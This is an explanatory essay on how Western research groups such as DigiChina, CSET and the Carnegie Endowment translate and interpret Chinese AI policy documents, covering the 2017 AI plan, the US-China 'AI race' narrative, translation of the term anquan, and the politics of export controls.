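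On the same day, DigiChina published *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), in which the translators disagreed about the plan. Creemers called it "not a moonshot" and compared it to a list for Santa, with little on how to achieve its aims except by spending money. He thought some phrases were included only to soothe rival parts of the bureaucracy. But he expected real resources to follow, and warned against reading the plan as merely a ploy for world domination. Triolo and Webster saw the influence of a declining science ministry that wanted to stay relevant, and doubted that government planners would lead a field in which private companies had the data and the talent. Kania found an "extensive and detailed agenda" with significant funding behind it, and thought China might surpass the United States.

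Later evidence supports parts of each reading. MacroPolo, a now-closed China research group, agreed with Creemers that the plan lacked a detailed roadmap. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, pointed out that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the state set targets. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* retrospectively described the plan's targets as "educated guesses", but also noted the remarkable effort that officials and companies had made since. Chinese models are now only months behind the best American ones, so Kania's warning seems more justified than it did in 2017.

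### How the plan became a race

The story of an AI race predates DigiChina's translation. On July 21, 2017, eleven days before the translation appeared, a news report carried the headline "World dominance in three steps". A member of a defense forum copied the report into the forum's *Chinese Economics Thread* and apologized for the "stupid title".

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) traces what American companies and officials did next. The defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that described the United States as on the verge of a contest as momentous as the space race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead, and in 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions in urging technology companies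 to work with the military. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

Most of these people invoked Chinese ambition in general without quoting the plan. The connection is closer for Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Siegel said Schmidt had once thought China's prospects were modest, and that the plan seemed to change his mind. By late 2017 he was warning publicly that China was winning. He then proposed a national commission on AI and security, became its chairman, and in 2021 delivered a report that called for far more military spending on AI. A trade war had already begun to sour relations, and Siegel thought some version of the race story would have spread without him.

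Transformer's author co-wrote the research behind the article, so the article is an argument as well as a history. It is hard to dismiss as writing that serves its main funder, Coefficient Giving, because it criticizes work at CSET and the RAND Corporation that Coefficient Giving also paid for, and it discloses that funding.

The 2017 plan shows that Beijing considered AI a field of international competition and wanted military benefits from it. It contains much less support for the stronger claim that the first country to reach AGI wins for good. The section on objectives mentions neither AGI nor the United States, and describes no point after which other countries are shut out. Sam Altman of OpenAI went well beyond the plan's contents in 2017 when, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, he told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan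 Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Skeptics of the race story also have gaps in their evidence. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2025 that there was little evidence of a top-down Chinese effort to build AGI. But he acknowledged that he could not see into China's defense sector, as the forum post *PLA Daily translation* points out. Official language has also hardened, so someone who argues for a race today has better Chinese evidence than the sentence from 2017. In DigiChina's 2026 forum, the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the new Five-Year Plan, up from six in the previous one, and quoted a passage on winning "the strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition".

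### The generative AI rules of April 2023

On April 11, 2023, just over four months after ChatGPT launched, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI and gave the public until May 10 to comment. DigiChina sent subscribers a full translation the next day. Four people translated the rules, including Creemers and Helen Toner (then at CSET). Webster edited their translation and consulted a rival one.

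Speed mattered because foreign companies and researchers had a month to respond to the draft. The CAC then revised the rules significantly before they took effect on August 15, so an analysis published that summer would have described an obsolete draft.

Some AI safety readers used machine translation instead of waiting for a human translator. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Cyberspace Administration of China draft of regulation* (2023), reproduced the draft in a machine translation that was readable but confusing in places. The translation rendered the CAC as "the national network information department", where DigiChina added the regulator's usual English name in brackets. It also rendered a ban on profiling users as a ban on "portraits". In Article 3, it translated *anquan* as "safe", in "safe and reliable software", while DigiChina used "secure and reliable".

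One commenter under the text called the draft reasonable consumer protection with little connection to "safety concerns". That description fits the articles on personal data, complaints and overuse, but it overlooks Article 4, which required generated content to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and banned anything that might subvert state power. Some safety readers hoped to influence Chinese rules as well as understand them, and the same page encouraged everyone to email comments to the CAC.

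### A scholars' draft that looked like a law

On the day those rules took effect, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, released version 1.0 of a model AI law, a much broader text with the words "expert suggestion draft" in its title. The State Council had recently announced that it would work on an AI law, and the team, led by the legal scholar Zhou Hui, wanted to give legislators something to refer to.

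Under the draft, a new National AI Office would keep a "negative list" of risky AI products and services. Anyone who wanted to develop or offer something on the list would first need a permit, and the office would normally have 45 days to decide on a complete application. Everything else would need only a filing. Providers of listed systems would have to make sure people could step in or take over at any time while the AI ran by itself. Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many products, would need an independent body of mostly outside members to oversee their work. Fines for serious violations could reach 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue.

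Webster's introduction to DigiChina's *Forum* on the text described it as a scholars' draft whose connection to any eventual law was "uncertain". He recalled that a government office had once asked academy scholars to work on a privacy law. They produced a draft in 2005, but the effort stalled for years, and little of their text is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

The contributors were less consistent. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI stressed that the draft was early and non-governmental, then cited its provisions on human control as further evidence of "a degree of convergence" between Chinese and international experts. Qiheng Chen thought the draft suggested that the coming law would cover both single-purpose and general-purpose models. Mingli Shi and Zhou both pointed out that the drafters had not explained what would go on the negative list, so nobody could tell how strict the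 law would be. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer, added that, to his knowledge, nobody had enforced the provisions on harmful automated decisions already in China's privacy law.

Outside the forum, descriptions of the draft did not always make its status clear. Trivium China reported within three days, in *An artificial artificial intelligence law* (2023), that policymakers had not written it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* ran the headline "First preview of China's AI Law released", although the text below said that a government body would draft the real one. An online bibliography's abstract of Webster (2023), *Forum*, describes the scholars' draft as reflecting "China's emerging approach" to regulation, the inference Webster had cautioned against. The following year, CSET similarly introduced a different group's draft, Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic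 of China*, as "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law", though it added that the text had circulated among legal scholars.

None of these sources describes a draft as a law in force. The more likely error is to treat one team's proposal as the state's intention, which is unsafe because there are two drafts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the academy's model law as centralized and precautionary, and the later scholars' draft as flexible and tiered. According to Global Times, a party-run newspaper, scholars normally supply two or three versions before an important law.

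Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) reported that the State Council would submit a draft to the legislature that year, but China has still not passed a general AI law. In DigiChina's 2026 forum, the law professor Angela Zhang offered the plausible explanation that Chinese regulators often let a technology develop and put off sweeping legislation until its problems become obvious. She thought they were treating generative AI this way. The new Five-Year Plan instead calls for legislation in narrower areas such as "intelligent driving". A safety reader who took the 2023 draft as a preview of the official law would have expected it to create permits for risky AI research, but more than three years later that law has still not been passed.

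### What full translations leave open

Because DigiChina publishes whole documents, readers can check a quotation against its context. Someone who sees the 2030 goal quoted, for example, can find the admission about chips and talent a few pages earlier. Not many readers seem to do this, judging by how the goal has been quoted.

Someone also has to choose which documents to translate. DigiChina's topic tags include data governance, personal information, semiconductors, military-civil fusion and China's digital currency, but not AI safety or frontier risk, most likely because its contributors know technology law and industrial policy best. Outsiders sometimes supply the translations. Concordia AI, which promotes AI safety work in China, organized the translation of the 2023 model law, and two of its staff edited the translation. DigiChina disclosed this at the top of the page and added that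 it had not edited the text for accuracy. Concordia's Zhou then interpreted the draft in the forum, so an organization with a stake in the subject provided both the English text and one of the first readings of it.

The model law's translators also explained how they translated *anquan*. They wrote "security" where they thought the drafters meant cybersecurity, data or social stability, "safety" where the meaning was closer to what AI safety researchers discuss, and "safety/security" where both seemed intended. The policy is sensible, but a reader who searches the English for "safety" finds passages that the translators judged relevant.

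The Chinese term often translated as AGI, 通用人工智能, has caused more trouble. CSET has stated that China announced its intent to create AGI in the 2017 plan, and the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) also begins its account with that plan. Siegel doubts this reading because such a large goal would be unlikely to appear in a passage on basic research. In March 2026, LessWrong readers had the same argument about the Five-Year Plan in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*. One of them thought the phrase was ambiguous and expected misunderstandings in both directions. DigiChina published both readings in its own forum that month, which was probably the most honest course. Triolo wrote that the plan would explore "artificial general intelligence", while Johanna Costigan, who edited the forum with Webster, translated the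 same words as "general-purpose AI" and took them as a sign of restraint.

DigiChina seems to have drawn little public criticism. Siegel's remarks on "primary" are close to criticism, but she didn't name the project or call its translation wrong. One could also object that several contributors work for consultancies and law firms whose clients do business in China, and so have reason to prefer calm relations. But the project has also included more alarming views, such as Kania's 2017 contribution.

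Webster also states his own opinions publicly. He told Transformer that Americans treat AGI as "a heroic narrative", with one lab or system carrying humanity into a new era, and that he sees little of this in China. After nine days there in 2025, he told Hendrix that a Chinese event on AI is more likely to be about factories or power grids than about superintelligence. He also criticized Beijing's new plan for global AI governance as "pretty fluffy", with no specific commitments, and said that China's rules on generative AI serve political censorship as well as public safety.

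He also said that he was "quite agnostic" about whether AI poses an existential risk, and that nothing in Chinese regulation seriously addresses it. TC260's 2024 safety framework has a passage on machines competing for control, but the framework isn't binding, so it doesn't contradict his remark about regulation. Still, an editor who worried more about such risks might have spent more of DigiChina's limited time on texts like it.

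## CSET: translation and analysis for Washington's security officials

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translates Chinese documents mainly for US officials who work on export controls, military technology and the protection of American research, whereas DigiChina publishes them for a general audience. CSET is part of Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He opened the center in January 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good and ranks an AI catastrophe among the greatest dangers.

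CSET's staff had given 200 briefings to policymakers by May 2020. At its third anniversary, it reported 53 full-time employees and 357 translations of Chinese and Russian documents. Officials still hear from it often. In 2025 its analysts testified about trade secrets and Chinese technology transfer to House and Senate committees. In April 2026 another analyst, Andrew Lohn, was the first witness at a hearing on China's acquisition of data held by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress (*April 30 2026 Hearing Transcript*, 2026).

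CSET's funding has changed since its founding. In the *2023 Annual Report*, then-director Dewey Murdick promised to diversify it. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists gifts of at least $1 million each from Google's charitable arm and Craig Falls, a six-figure gift from Eric Schmidt, and smaller gifts from Apple and the defense contractor Leidos. Coefficient Giving is not on the list, but the list covers only that year's gifts and may omit payments from older grants. So anyone who attributes CSET's current work to effective altruist money is probably relying on old information. The newer donors have their own interests. Nvidia, for example, which gave less than $15,000, sells the chips that export controls are meant to keep out of China.

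### What CSET translates

Ben Murphy, who manages the translations, came to CSET after 14 years at the Central Intelligence Agency, where his jobs included linguist, analyst and editor, according to CSET's *Ben Murphy*. His team built a glossary of more than 15,000 Chinese technical terms. Murdick had urged him for years to share it, and anyone can now use it.

CSET chooses documents that match the interests of Washington's security officials. Early translations that it promoted included a local government's plan for "military-civil fusion" (the sharing of technology between civilian companies and the armed forces) and a defense agency's document on emerging technologies of interest to the military. Others described a scheme to recruit foreign scientists and a set of new pilot zones for AI. When the science ministry announced an expert group to advise it on AI, CSET added background on every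 member.

They include documents on AI safety. In a late 2025 newsletter, Friedland (2025) listed three new translations, two of them draft national standards for the data used in generative AI. The title of one, "Cybersecurity Technology – Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications", shows how awkward *anquan* can be to translate. The word appears twice in the Chinese title, translated once as part of "cybersecurity" and once as "safety".

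CSET's translators explain such choices in footnotes, which busy officials can skip and careful readers can use to question a translation. Their standard note on *anquan* distinguishes accidental harm (safety) from deliberate harm (security) and leaves the choice of word to the translator. CSET's translation of the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* has a similar note on 强国, literally "strong nation", which is translated as "world power" in a geopolitical sense and "powerhouse" in phrases such as "manufacturing powerhouse". For "cyber powerhouse", the note lists other possible translations and refers readers to a DigiChina essay.

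CSET also opens each translation with a short introduction on why the document matters. For the manufacturing plan, CSET highlights the plan's unusual detail on particular industries and its emphasis on AI agents. Many readers probably read only the introduction, so CSET's framing may have more influence than its word choices in the translation.

### The AI Plus opinions

On August 26, 2025, the State Council released its opinions on "Artificial Intelligence+", usually called AI Plus. These "opinions" are instructions to every province and ministry. They call for smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and an adoption rate above 90% by 2030, in fields from farming and health care to government services. CSET's English version, *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), is dated September 24. An outside company, Etcetera Language Group, translated it and Murphy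 edited it. Sinocism also published an English version, *Opinion of the State Council* (2025), with the Chinese under each English paragraph, but CSET went on to translate the plans that followed for manufacturing, energy and education. It linked them to the original, so readers can trace the order down through the bureaucracy.

The translator's choice of English word for *anquan* matters in this text. Clause 14, the part an AI safety reader would most want, deals with hallucinations, algorithmic bias and the opacity of models, and calls for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Most of the risks it names are accidental, yet its English heading is "Boost security capability levels". Someone who searched the document for "safety" would find passages on public safety but miss this heading. CSET's three-sentence introduction doesn't mention the clause, though it does mention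 that the policy supports research on "various AI paths", which comes from a brief passage on basic research.

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, cited the translation to show that Beijing has made wide adoption the organizing principle of its AI policy. Ngor Luong, who had previously written reports for CSET, argued that chip controls can do little about the data China gathers by using AI in its factories. In 2024 the commission had urged Congress to fund a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, so her paper gave it a rather different picture of what China is trying to do.

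Other readers of the opinions disagree about whether they show a push for AGI. Transformer correctly notes that the opinions never mention it. The Jamestown Foundation's China Brief (2025) nevertheless treats them, together with a meeting at the industry ministry that June, as proof that AGI is "now written into China's operating system for modernization". The opinions support research on new model designs and don't rule out a separate AGI effort, but evidence of an AGI drive would have to come from elsewhere.

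### Disagreement among CSET's analysts

William Hannas, CSET's lead analyst, and Huey-Meei Chang, its senior specialist on Chinese science and technology, have long warned that China is working toward general AI by several routes. For their 2022 report *China's Advanced AI Research*, they used open Chinese sources to identify 30 institutions working on machine learning, brain-inspired AI or brain-computer interfaces. In December 2025 they and two co-authors published a report on "embodied AI", which CSET says China is embracing. In an article in *The Diplomat* in autumn 2025, they complained that although DeepSeek's success had made Westerners take Chinese AI seriously, it had also led them to imagine that large statistical models were China's only path to AGI.

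CSET has good evidence that Chinese researchers are trying several approaches to AGI. Transformer reports much the same, noting that Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute for general AI, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao both think true AGI needs a body that acts in the physical world. Transformer takes this as a sign that China is not in the race Americans imagine, while CSET's annual report calls the same research an "aggressive pursuit" of AGI that could threaten American leadership.

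Much of the disagreement comes from the ambiguous Chinese term for AGI. Luong, citing the 2022 report by Hannas and his colleagues, took it to mean broadly capable AI. If that is right, dozens of institutes can pursue "general AI" without any of them trying to build what OpenAI or Anthropic mean by AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that Chinese leaders see AI as a tool for economic and social goals a few years ahead. Transformer also reported that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize computing power. Given this evidence, the warnings about variety seem sound, but the word "aggressive" is too strong.

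Hannas and Chang also study how China acquires foreign technology, as did Anna Puglisi. In a podcast interview that CSET publicized, she described how widely Chinese spies had penetrated American business, government and universities. Another analyst, Emily Weinstein, created the *Chinese Talent Program Tracker*, which catalogs a few dozen Chinese programs for recruiting scholars and students. The programs serve civilian as well as military goals, and one recruits meteorologists.

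Before joining CSET, Helen Toner worked at Open Philanthropy and then lived in Beijing, where she studied Chinese AI for the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to Georgetown University's *Helen Toner*. In June 2023 she, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding published "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" in *Foreign Affairs*. They found that Chinese language models were years behind American ones, noted that Beijing's own rules weighed on developers, and concluded that regulating AI in the United States would not give China the lead. The gap between the models is now a matter of months, so that finding is out of date. Their point about Chinese regulation has held up better, because Beijing has kept adding rules for AI services.

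In 2025 Toner's colleagues Jessica Ji, Vikram Venkatram and Mina Narayanan made a related case in *The Hill*, arguing that a proposal in Congress to stop American states from regulating AI would stifle innovation and even endanger national security. Their appeal to security reflects CSET's audience. The center's analysts disagree about China and about regulation, but they all write for readers who want to know what serves American power and who would be hard to persuade that regulation is worth some loss of American advantage.

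Toner has run the center since taking over from Murdick in September 2025. In the annual report, she promised more work on the Chinese and American technology industries and on the security and governance of the most advanced AI. The center will also keep working on Hannas's subjects, according to the report.

### Jacobin's charge

*Jacobin*, an American socialist magazine, has accused CSET of helping to start a new cold war. Its February 2024 article *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, by Jacob Davis, argued that the Biden White House had an "open-door policy" for effective altruist think tanks, and that they used it to push a hawkish agenda on China by presenting AI as a new arms race. Davis considered this the most dangerous thing the movement had done. His main example was the October 2022 export controls, which cut China off from advanced chips and the equipment to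 make them. He wrote that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET. Senior White House figures in a position to dictate the rules had earlier, as members or alumni of CSET, written and spoken about using export rules to hold back Chinese AI.

He had set out the evidence nine months earlier in Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023). Longtermists, who overlap with effective altruists, give great moral weight to the distant future. The evidence concerned four people in particular.

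| Person | Place at CSET | What they said about controls | Government post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director | Urged Congress in 2020 to seek multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment | White House, 2021–2022 |
| Saif Khan | Researcher | Argued for controls in CSET papers and to the Senate in March 2021 | National Security Council, from April 2021 |
| Carrick Flynn | Author of a 2020 brief | Recommended tighter controls | None |
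| Kevin Wolf | Senior fellow from 2022 | Praised the October controls to Congress in 2023 | Commerce Department, 2010–2017 |

The careers and statements are public, and they show real influence. Transformer cites a *Wired* report that traced the key work on the controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. The report named Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, who is now at Anthropic. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) quotes a *Politico* investigation that found Open Philanthropy had given tens of millions of dollars to AI and biosecurity researchers at CSET, the RAND Corporation and other think tanks.

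But evidence of influence doesn't show that CSET directed the policy. Only Matheny and Khan were in government when officials wrote the rules. Wolf had left years earlier, and his knowledge of how the rules came about doesn't show that he shaped them. The evidence also includes no draft, instruction or witness that connects the contents of the rules to CSET or its funder. In 2023 Davis allowed that the policy might not be the direct product of longtermists, but said it at least had their enthusiastic approval. By February 2024, citing that same article, he was claiming that CSET had "carefully" directed it.

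"Hawkish" fairly describes the export controls, whose supporters openly wanted to slow China down, but it fits CSET as a whole less well. When Khan asked for controls in his Senate testimony, he also asked the government to look for ways to work with China to avoid "races to the bottom". Davis found this paradoxical, but many people in AI safety hold both views. Some effective altruists remember the early CSET as a calming influence because its researchers showed that Chinese AI was less advanced than Washington feared. Others in the movement respond that the export controls were meant to beat China, whatever else CSET published.

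Neither CSET nor Open Philanthropy seems to have answered *Jacobin* in public. CSET's general position is that its work is independent of "government, funder or ideological perspectives". The most detailed replies came from readers on an effective altruist forum, in the thread *Linkpost: Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*. One of them disputed Davis's claim that the controls had wrecked global supply chains, and pointed out that the article blamed them for both a shortage of chips and a glut. This reader rejected most of the article but agreed that CSET had been "a major contributor" to the controls and that the rise in tension was worrying, which supports Davis better than much of what he wrote.

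*Jacobin* has kept up the argument, now mainly against Anthropic. In June 2026, its article *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI* accused the company, "along with affiliated individuals and groups", of lobbying long and successfully for strict export controls.

### The opposite charge

People on the right have attacked the same movement for being soft on China. In *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*, a commentary for the Daily Caller News Foundation, Erwin compared effective altruists to hippies who thought America could get along with the Soviets by destroying its own nuclear weapons. Erwin was criticizing the movement in general, and the criticism would be hard to defend if applied to CSET, given the export controls and the years of work on Chinese espionage.

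The charge that CSET is too close to the AI safety movement is better supported. *Politico*'s investigation presented CSET's grants as part of a "sprawling web" of influence Open Philanthropy had built in Washington. Toner used to work for Open Philanthropy. In the summer of 2025, shortly before she took over CSET, it held a closed workshop on automating AI research, a subject that AI insiders were discussing much more than policymakers were. Outsiders can still check how well CSET supports its claims. ChinaTalk's *CSET* gave the center its first award for think tank of the year and praised its reports for stating how confident the authors were in each claim, which few think tanks do.

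### Beijing closes the databases

CSET's research also drew a reaction in Beijing. In May 2023 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that China had restricted foreign access to its databases, partly because American think tanks had used them. According to extracts published in *China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime* (Schneider and Zhang, 2023), the CAC told Chinese data providers that March to limit overseas access to company registrations, patents, procurement documents, academic journals and official yearbooks. Officials had noticed two CSET publications, Weinstein's tracker and *Silicon Twist* (2022). *Silicon Twist* used military procurement records to study how China's armed forces obtain advanced chips designed by American companies. Officials had also noticed testimony on the Chinese military by Elsa Kania, a translator of the 2017 AI plan who was then at another think tank, the Center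 for a New American Security (CNAS).

The restrictions certainly happened. In CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid*, a spokesperson confirmed that the center, like many universities, was notified in March of changes to its access to CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic papers. The motive is less certain because the account of it comes from unnamed people who had consulted the Chinese authorities. They said the think tank reports triggered one part of a wider campaign to control what the world hears about China, so saying that CSET caused the blackout would be an exaggeration.

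CSET researchers replied in Time that their work was accurate and balanced, and that Beijing had made a strategic mistake. Without data, they argued, Washington would listen more to analysts who assume the worst, and might waste money on threats that didn't exist. CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) likewise warned of miscalculation. The argument is a good one, though both organizations had lost a source they needed. It is also a little at odds with CSET's record, since some Chinese officials told the *Journal*'s sources that think tanks had used this data to justify a hard line.

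The loss of access affected China researchers generally. Research groups that had never written about the military had trouble renewing subscriptions to Wind, a provider of economic data, and to CNKI. Some turned to other material. Radio Free Asia's *Researchers grapple with the tightened data landscape in China* describes a German researcher, Kai von Carnap, who used language-processing software to study debates on Chinese social media. MERICS, a China research institute in Berlin, expected foreign discussion to rely on a narrower range of evidence, much of which the authorities leave accessible because it suits them.

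The closure was only partial. By September 2025 CSET had analyzed nearly 3,000 contract awards for military AI and found newer private suppliers working alongside the traditional state-owned contractors. Policy documents remain easy to get, because the party needs its own officials to read them. Purchase records, company filings and dissertations, which would show whether anyone carries the policies out, are harder to find. An AI safety reader can still learn that the State Council ordered ministries to set up warning systems for AI risks, but will have more trouble learning who has built one.

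## The Carnegie Endowment: how Chinese AI rules are made, and whether Beijing's views are changing

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment try to find out who put each requirement into China's AI rules, and why. Matt Sheehan has done most of this work. He lived in China from 2010 to 2016, partly as a correspondent, and then led research on Chinese technology at MacroPolo, as he recounts in *About Matt*. At Carnegie he planned three papers on China's AI regulations, and the first two came out in July 2023 and February 2024. He starts with the finished text of a rule and traces its terms and requirements back to the people who first proposed them, a method he calls reverse engineering.

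### Two Western habits

Sheehan wrote the series to counter Western commentary that dismisses Chinese rules because the party can ignore them, or that invokes China to win arguments at home.

Chinese companies change their products when new rules arrive, which is the best answer to the dismissive view. A 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms required platforms to protect workers scheduled by algorithms. An engineering manager at a food delivery company later told Sheehan that adjusting the delivery algorithm had become a top priority (*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, 2024). Meituan, one of the two dominant delivery companies, stated in a public filing that its system calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. Sheehan didn't establish whether couriers' lives improved, and anecdotes suggested that the work was still grueling.

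The dismissive view has some basis, though. Some provisions are too vague to enforce, such as an order to "actively transmit positive energy". Sheehan also concedes that the rules protect Chinese citizens from companies but not from the party-state. So AI safety readers can expect Chinese rules to affect how companies build chatbots, but not to restrain the security services.

The second habit is hard for any interpreter with policy views to avoid. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) told American readers that China had written the world's most detailed AI regulations without dramatically slowing innovation. Advocates of regulation in the United States can use that claim. But Sheehan specifies what he would borrow, such as model registration and standards written with industry, and what he would reject, such as controls on speech.

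### The policy funnel

Sheehan describes Chinese rulemaking as a "policy funnel" with four layers, from which a final rule emerges:

1. **Real-world trigger.** A new technology, business model or scandal creates a problem. Economic and political conditions limit what regulators can afford to do about it.
2. **Party ideology.** Xi Jinping's priorities and the party's view of the world determine what counts as a problem and which solutions are off the table.
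3. **Debate.** Scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue over what to do. Sheehan calls this layer the "world of ideas".
4. **Bureaucracy.** Ministries compete to own the issue. In the first AI regulations the CAC won, and it relied on outside experts, sometimes more than a hundred for a single regulation, because it knew more about censorship than about algorithms.
5. **Final rule.** The CAC sends its text around its own bureaus and then to other ministries, publishes a draft for comment, consults the ministries again and issues the result, often with co-signers.

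In practice, as Sheehan stresses, proposals bounce back and forth between the layers.

Sheehan found no sign that Xi intervened directly in AI regulation up to 2023, the way he did in the Covid lockdowns and the cancellation of Ant Group's share sale. This is his most useful finding for foreign readers, many of whom imagine Xi making every decision. State media didn't credit Xi with directing the rules, and the rules weren't as uncompromising as policies he had shaped himself. Xi set the direction, and people several levels below him worked out the details. Many of those people publish, so outsiders can read their work.

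### From face swaps to a rule on "deep synthesis"

The rule on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI, shows how the funnel works. In February 2019 an internet user called "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from a 1994 television series with one actress's face replaced by another's. The clip went viral and prompted an argument about copyright and consent. He removed it and apologized within two days. By April a legislative subcommittee had proposed changes to the civil code to ban such use of a person's likeness. That August a face-swapping app, Zao, became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and another outcry followed.

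Ideology mattered little in this case. Sheehan found no long doctrinal debate, since the danger of fabricated images was obvious to officials. By contrast, the *People's Daily* ran a series of editorials against news apps that choose stories by algorithm, because an algorithm had taken over the party's power to decide which news people see.

In early 2019 the CAC had already asked an industry alliance to study deepfakes. The alliance, which CAICT leads in practice, set up a committee that collected examples from companies and worked on ways to test detection software. Chinese journalists also read foreign work on the subject. A *Beijing Youth Daily* article on the Face Change Bro affair cited a video explainer from the Carnegie Endowment.

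Companies then joined in. Tencent had large ambitions for AI-generated media, and in May 2020 its research institute published a report that called the word "deepfake" unscientific and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The institute accepted that some regulation might be necessary but warned against rushing. No state media outlet had used the new term before the report.

Meanwhile, in November 2019, the CAC and two other agencies had issued a stopgap that banned using deep learning to create fake news and required labels on fabricated audio and video. Its wording was so loose that its scope was unclear. A year later the party's Central Committee put deepfakes on its list of internet problems that needed legislation. The CAC published a full draft of the rules in January 2022 and signed the final version that November with the industry and public security ministries.

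The title used Tencent's term. The rule required watermarks on synthetic content and visible labels where it might mislead people. Providers also had to remind users to get people's consent before altering their faces or voices, and to file their algorithms in a government registry. Tencent may have come to regret that the rule adopted its term, because the rule also covered the many harmless uses its report had described, including AI-generated text. Five days after the signing, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and regulators soon decided they needed another rule.

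### How far to trust the model

Sheehan has good evidence for the origin of the protection for delivery workers, because advisers who helped with the regulation told him that a 2020 magazine exposé had prompted it. For Tencent, he has only the sequence of events, and he calls the way its term entered the draft a mystery. His method also makes outsiders look more influential than they are, because working backward from a finished rule turns up the ideas that succeeded and misses those that officials ignored.

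Others see less influence. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes intense academic debate that seems to have had limited effect on recent policy. A Lawfare article argues that people in China have little say over the technological future being built in their name. Sheehan's own material partly supports this. Academics and magazine writers could take part in the debate, but police were detaining the leaders of delivery workers' strikes while ministries were drafting protections for those workers.

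The model has a mixed record as a forecast, and it seems easier to predict who will shape a Chinese rule than when it will appear. In 2023 Sheehan thought a draft of the national AI law could appear late that year or in 2024, but China has not passed such a law since. The rules on generative AI developed much as the funnel would suggest. The April 2023 draft required training data to be true and accurate, which is a nearly impossible standard. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how scholars published proposed changes while companies, especially Baidu, lobbied quietly. The final version in July adopted many of the scholars' suggestions.

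### The August 2024 essay

Chinese scientists' views on catastrophic risk matter if scholars' ideas can become rules. In August 2024 Sheehan argued that China's views on AI safety were changing quickly. He cited research papers, statements by scientists and official documents as "mounting evidence" that China shared Western concerns about extreme risks.

His earliest research paper was from 2021. In it, Gao Wen, who directs a major laboratory, and his co-authors warned that an AI able to improve itself repeatedly could far surpass human abilities, and that the result would be catastrophic without countermeasures. Gao had lectured the Politburo on AI, so he was not a fringe figure. By 2024 several leading universities were publishing on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, though Chinese companies published little. These papers are good evidence that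 serious researchers were working on the problem, but weak evidence that even they considered it urgent, since Gao described AGI as a distant possibility at a Shanghai conference in July 2024.

The scientists' statements were more emphatic. Andrew Yao, probably China's most respected computer scientist, joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in October 2023 on a paper that warned of the possible "marginalization or extinction of humanity". They wanted large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Another co-author, Xue Lan, chaired the expert committee behind the 2021 ethical norms on human control of AI. In March 2024 Yao and the head of Zhipu AI signed a joint statement on red lines at a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing. Sheehan gives these statements weight because academics advise the Chinese government more than company executives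 do, whereas in the United States executives dominate the debate. The statements show that people with access to officials were worried, but not how many of their colleagues agreed, since scientists who attend such meetings probably already care about the subject.

The official documents carried more authority but were less specific. The most important was the decision of the party's Third Plenum in July 2024, whose clause on AI reads differently in two translations:

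| Translator | English text |
|---|---|
| The party's official version | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" |
| Sheehan's more direct version | "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system" |

Both translations use "safety" for *anquan*, but they suggest different commitments. "Oversight systems" could mean almost any monitoring, including what the CAC already did. A "supervision and regulation system" sounds like a new regime with rules and perhaps its own regulator.

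Sheehan's case that the party had large-scale dangers in mind rests on the clause's position in the decision. But the clause directly before it calls for stronger cybersecurity, which somewhat supports a narrower reading. The decision shows little more than that the leadership wanted some kind of AI oversight.

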